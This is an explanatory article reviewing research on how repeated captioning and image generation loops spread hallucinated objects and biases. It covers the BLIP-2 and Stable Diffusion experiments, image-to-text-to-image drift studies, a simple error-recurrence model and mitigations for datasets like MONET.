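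The expansion step can add objects too. Qwen3-4B works from the text alone, so any detail it adds reflects what usually appears in such descriptions. These additions affect which objects appear together in the dataset, but they aren't hallucinations, because no image exists yet for the text to contradict.

Aubin and colleagues filtered the generated images for problems such as unsafe content, watermarks and duplicates, but these filters don't compare an image with its prompt. They acknowledge that the generated content may reflect the models' hallucinations and stylistic biases, and that using several models only partly solves this.

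To test how much generated material a generator can be trained on before its output gets worse, they also trained six generators on ImageNet photographs mixed with different shares of images from FLUX.2-klein-4B.

| Share of generated images | FID | Variety among images for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
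| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

Adding generated images also improved the match between text and image. In this test, a quarter of real photographs was enough to preserve variety. But the test covered only one round, and FLUX.2-klein-4B had been trained on other data, so the new generators weren't training on their own output. The scores also don't show whether particular objects became too common.

### Ten rounds with BLIP-2 and Stable Diffusion

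Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, repeatedly trained a captioner, BLIP-2, and a generator, Stable Diffusion (version 1.5 in the paper's text, 1.4 in its tables), on generated data. Both models started from 1,000 image-caption pairs from COCO.

When the researchers trained the generator alone, it generated an image for each of the 1,000 human captions, trained on those images paired with the same captions, and repeated both steps with its updated weights. When they trained the captioner alone, it described the 1,000 photographs, trained on its own descriptions, and described the photographs again. They updated all of a model's weights in each round and added no new human data.

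In the second setup, one model trained while the other stayed frozen and supplied new labels. For example, a frozen captioner wrote a new caption for each generated image before the generator trained on the pair. In the third setup, both models trained on the synthetic pairs.

The table gives the results after ten rounds. As before, a lower FID is better. BLEU@4 measures how many runs of up to four words a caption shares with human captions. Its maximum is 1, and higher is better.

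| Setup | FID of the generator's images | BLEU@4 of the captioner's text |
|---|---|---|
| Each model trained alone | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| One model trained, the other frozen | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models trained | 312.5 | 0.009 |

Each of the first two rows combines an experiment that trained the generator with one that trained the captioner. The caption scores are less certain than the image scores, because the standard deviations are 0.012 for the captioner alone and 0.018 with a frozen generator.

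Hu and colleagues conclude that a frozen model trained on human data acts as an anchor, while two changing models reinforce each other's errors. The results also fit a simpler explanation. BLIP-2's captions became less grammatical when it trained on its own text. If the same happened when both models trained, the generator was learning from worse captions, which alone could have raised its FID. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by freezing a captioner after it had deteriorated and using it to caption the images.

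Other results in the paper suggest that the loop was not the main problem. In one comparison, the generator kept training on images from its original version instead of making new ones each round. Its FID was 242.1, only 11 points better than in the full loop. The same change raised the captioner's BLEU@4 to 0.039, higher than with a frozen generator.

The training was also unusually intensive. Each round ran for 2,000 steps of eight images, so the generator trained on each of its 1,000 images 16 times per round. The researchers charted FID for groups of 200 test images. Samples that small bias FID upwards, so these values can't be compared with the FIDs of 5 to 30 in larger studies.

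Some of the benefit from new captions may not come from accuracy. Putting "#" in front of every caption lowered the FID from 253.2 to 245.2, and using "A bright image of" instead lowered it to 238.9. Hu and colleagues suggest that any new wording helps, because the generator is no longer trained to link a familiar caption to both real and synthetic images. Adding images from a second generator helped more than the frozen captioner did. The FID was 207.3 with another version of Stable Diffusion and 194.2 with Flux.1.

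The study did not measure hallucination. BLEU@4 can fall because a caption is longer or phrased differently, and FID doesn't use captions. Hallucination would have been easy to measure for the captioner, because it described COCO photographs, and CHAIR can count the objects a caption mentions that are absent from those photographs.

### Why images can match their captions better as they get worse

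In the generator's loop, the CLIP score rose over the rounds, so the images matched their captions better even as their quality fell. Hu and colleagues explain that the generator gradually left out background objects and fine textures that the captions didn't mention.

A simple model shows why this raises the score. Suppose an image's vector gives equal weight to each of the $n$ things it shows, and the caption mentions $m$ of them and nothing else. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is then

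$$\cos = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

Suppose an image shows 16 things and its caption mentions four of them. If the image and caption are each represented by a vector with a 1 for every thing included and a 0 for everything else, their cosine similarity is 0.5. If the generator then drops eight of the things the caption doesn't mention, the similarity rises to 0.71, even though the image shows no more of what the caption describes. CLIP's real vectors are more complicated, but the example shows why a rising CLIP score doesn't prove that a training loop is working well.

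After ten rounds, the captioner used about 200 more distinct tokens than a copy trained on human captions. Its CLIP score rose until the third round and then fell. Hu and colleagues think that the captions named more of the objects and properties in the photographs but became less grammatical, and that CLIP is not very sensitive to grammar. The larger vocabulary could also include more invented objects, which is another reason to measure CHAIR.

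The generator's images also became more saturated, and its pictures of people in various occupations showed women more often, though the training captions contained no gendered words. When the researchers reduced the saturation after each round, the shift reversed for most occupations. A training loop can therefore change what a generator draws for a given word even when the captions contain no false statements.

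### Converting images to text and back

Other researchers have repeatedly converted an image to text and the text back to an image without training the models further. This isolates what a single pass through a captioner and a generator loses.

In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to describe images and DALL-E 3 to generate them. They started with 60 COCO photographs, ten each of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants, and made 39 new images from each. GPT-4o then judged whether the original kind of object was still there.

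| Conversions | Images that still show the object |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 68.3% |
| 20 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 48.3% |
| 39 | 40.0% |

The net loss averages about 3.7% per conversion over the first ten conversions and 1.8% after that. In one series, a child playing with a frisbee on a beach had disappeared from the picture by the fifth generation, and by the nineteenth the picture showed robed figures around a cosmic mandala.

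Across all generations, about 80% of images in the people, train and apple series still showed the object, compared with 51% for toilets and 28% for fire hydrants. Images in the toilet series often still showed a bathroom but no toilet. Text and image matched slightly less well after DALL-E 3 drew an image from a description than after GPT-4o described an image, so the generator seems to have contributed somewhat more to the drift than the captioner.

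Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, used the same two models and found that a single concept disappeared or changed in 26.4% of five-round games. When they started with pairs of concepts, 246 of 400 pairs did not stay together in at least one of three games. They think captioners and generators both favour combinations that were common in training. In their examples, a captioner describes a cow as a pig, and a generator draws a balloon instead of a cherry.

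The study also tested models from StepFun and Qwen. Pairs of concepts that lasted longer in one company's models tended to last longer in another's, with a correlation of about 0.5. Switching to another company's models should therefore avoid some of these losses, but not all.

Researchers disagree about whether such loops converge. Conde and colleagues found no convergence in 40 generations. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran 700 loops of 100 rounds with SDXL and LLaVA. All 700 converged on a dozen motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. The longer runs and different models may explain the disagreement. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that consecutive images usually became similar from the second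 round onwards, but small changes in one direction can still add up.

A dataset like MONET puts a caption through this process once or twice, not 39 times, and most of its images are photographs, so the early losses are the relevant ones. If these losses also happen in training data, rare objects should become rarer as invented but typical objects become more common.

### Do captioners make more mistakes on generated images?

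If captioners hallucinate more on generated images, recaptioning those images adds more errors than recaptioning real photographs. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, using generated copies of photographs. GPT-4V described each photograph, and GPT-3.5 corrected the description using human annotations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated many candidate copies. The researchers discarded candidates with missing or additional objects and kept the ones most similar to the original.

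The table shows how six captioners described 1,004 photographs and their generated copies.

| Captioner | Named objects that are absent: photograph → copy | Real objects covered: photograph → copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 6.8% → 10.0% | 49.3% → 33.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.2% → 12.1% | 50.8% → 43.6% |
| LLaVA-v1 | 11.7% → 14.2% | 49.9% → 47.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 14.8% → 17.2% | 59.8% → 49.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 22.0% → 23.7% | 59.5% → 52.4% |
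| mPLUG-Owl | 22.1% → 22.2% | 49.9% → 45.3% |

All six models did worse on the copies, though mPLUG-Owl's error rate hardly changed. The gap remained when the researchers asked for brief captions or changed the temperature, which controls how random the wording is.

Imperfect copies could explain part of this. A correct caption would score lower on coverage if the copy had lost a cup that the annotations listed, and it would appear to hallucinate if it mentioned a spoon that the copy had gained. Most of the models also answered "yes" less often for the copies when asked whether an object was present, as expected if some objects were missing. The filtering should have removed the obvious cases, but it relied on an automatic segmentation tool.

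Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between photographs and copies to the component that passes visual information to the language model. The gap was smaller in a version of MiniGPT-4 without one such component, the Q-former, but the two versions also used different language models.

A newer test found a much smaller difference. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from six models to 750 questions about generated images and 750 about other images. The models hallucinated at least one word in 58.0% of answers about generated images and 56.1% of answers about the others.

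The two groups contained different mixes of questions, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of generated images. The models also answered questions instead of writing captions. Still, five of the six models are newer than LLaVA-1.5, and today's generated images look more like photographs than those from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the penalty that Gao and colleagues measured may well have shrunk. Nobody seems to have repeated their matched comparison with current models.

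### When errors level off and when they grow

Let $h(t)$ be the error rate in round $t$, such as the share of claims in the training captions that are false. A simple way to describe the next round is

$$h(t+1) = a + k\,h(t)$$

where $a$ is the error that each round adds whatever came before, and $k$ is the amount of error in the next round for each unit of error in this one. If $k$ is below 1, the error rate moves towards

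$$h^* = \frac{a}{1-k}$$

and stays there. If $k$ is exactly 1, it rises by $a$ every round. If $k$ is above 1, it grows faster and faster until nearly everything is wrong and the formula no longer applies. The table starts from an error rate of 5%, with $a$ at 2%.

| $k$ | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 6.0% | 8.4% | 9.5% | 10% |
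| 1 | 7.0% | 15% | 25% | keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 8.0% | 27% | 83% | keeps growing |

With $k$ at 0.3, the error rate falls, because the captions started with more errors than such a loop would sustain.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a result of this kind for models that label real data. In every round, people label some new examples and the current model labels others. If training adds a bias of at most $\delta$ to whatever the data contains, and model-labelled examples make up a share $s$ of the new data, the total added bias never exceeds

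$$\frac{\delta}{1-s}$$

This matches the recurrence with $a=\delta$ and $k=s$. The limit is $2\delta$ if the model labels half of the new examples and $10\delta$ if it labels nine-tenths.

The size of $\delta$ depends on how the model chooses its labels. In the paper's example, two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and one-third show doctors. A model that always gives the most likely label labels every photograph "nurse", while one that picks labels in proportion to their probabilities keeps the ratio. For the same reason, captioners that always write the most probable word should be less stable than those that sample. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments with text, toxicity and repetition grew less when the model sampled its words than when it searched for the most likely text.

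The theorem assumes that the images don't change, so it applies to a captioner that labels new photographs but not to a generator that also changes what the images show.

### What would fix k

Tencent's experiment with two sets of training captions gives a very rough estimate of how errors pass from one captioner to another. About 51.7% of the original Qwen2-VL-7B's captions contained an error, compared with 34.9% of captions from a model trained on them. For Tencent's improved captioner, the figures were 22.1% and 26.1%. A straight line through these two points has slope $k \approx 0.3$ and intercept $a \approx 19.5\%$. On this estimate, if each new captioner trained on the previous one's captions, the share of captions with an error would settle at about 28%.

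Two points can't show whether the relationship is linear, and the teachers and students may not have described the same test images. Their captions also differed in length. The estimate still suggests that a captioner doesn't simply copy its teacher's error rate, perhaps because it also learns from the images themselves.

To measure $k$ properly, researchers could train copies of a captioner on the same images, with a different known error rate in each copy's training captions, and have people check the captions each copy writes. A plot of the new error rate against the old one would have a slope of $k$ and an intercept of $a$. For a loop that includes a generator, they would also have to train the generator, generate images, recaption them and check the new captions. Rare names and common objects would need separate measurements, because $k$ could be below 1 on average and above 1 for some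 words.

Guidance makes that plausible. In the earlier example, buses appeared in 12% of images captioned "handbag" and 4% of all images, and an ideal generator at guidance strength 3 drew a bus in 59% of its images for that caption. Suppose 13% of each new dataset is generated, as in MONET, and the rest is the original photographs. If the share of all images with a bus stays at 4%, the share of handbag images with a bus rises from 12% to 18% after one round, then to 22%, and levels off at about 23%. If half of each dataset is generated, the share of handbag images with a bus rises to 36% after one round and levels off at about 56%.

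The false association grows in both cases, but the real photographs limit its growth. Even if every generated handbag picture included a bus, the total at MONET's share could not exceed 24%.

### Fresh photographs, better captioners and filters

The strongest evidence that such loops can seriously degrade models comes from research on model collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, use this term for the decline of generative models as more generated data enters their training. Rare content tends to disappear first. Xie and Hu describe the process as generally irreversible, which seems too strong for recaptioning, because a developer who has kept the original photographs can caption them again and train a new generator from scratch.

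The risk of collapse depends heavily on whether new data replaces the old data or is added to it. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which models avoided collapse when generated data accumulated alongside real data. The theory is less settled. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), one analysis guarantees stability if the first model is accurate enough and the share of clean data stays high, while another finds that collapse persists even with mixed data. Each round of training may need new real data.

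There is also direct evidence that amplification is not automatic. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) gradually replaced the photographs in COCO and CC3M with Stable Diffusion images and trained captioners on the results. Biases involving gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone did not consistently grow. The study measured social biases rather than invented objects, but one might have expected both to build up in a similar way.

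Fresh photographs solve only part of the problem, because a captioner will make the same errors on them as on old ones. But those errors can be corrected later. If a captioner adds a lamp to the caption of a photograph of a bare desk, a better captioner can remove it. Recaptioning doesn't remove the excess of lamps once a generator has drawn them, because the better captioner will correctly describe the lamps in the images.

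Better captioners have probably done the most so far to keep errors from building up. In the Seoul audit, a 2026 captioner made roughly a quarter to an eighth as many errors as the one behind Recap-DataComp-1B, depending on the judge. Developers can recaption old photographs with each new model instead of carrying earlier false captions forward. This lowers $k$ as well as $a$. It works less well for mistakes that successive captioners share, including any they learned from the same teacher.

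Filters lower $k$ in proportion to the share of errors they catch. A filter that removes 80% of inherited false claims would reduce a $k$ of 1.2 to 0.24. It can't catch objects that a generator has actually drawn, because the captions that mention them are true. To find those objects, developers have to compare how often they appear in generated images and in photographs.

MONET contains most of the data needed for such a comparison. Aubin and colleagues tagged every image with its source and released automatic detections of 80 kinds of object. Anyone could use these detections to check whether desks in the generated images have more lamps, or other related objects the detector covers, than desks in the photographs. The two groups also differ in subject and style, so the fairest test would compare each generated image with the photograph whose caption was used as its prompt.
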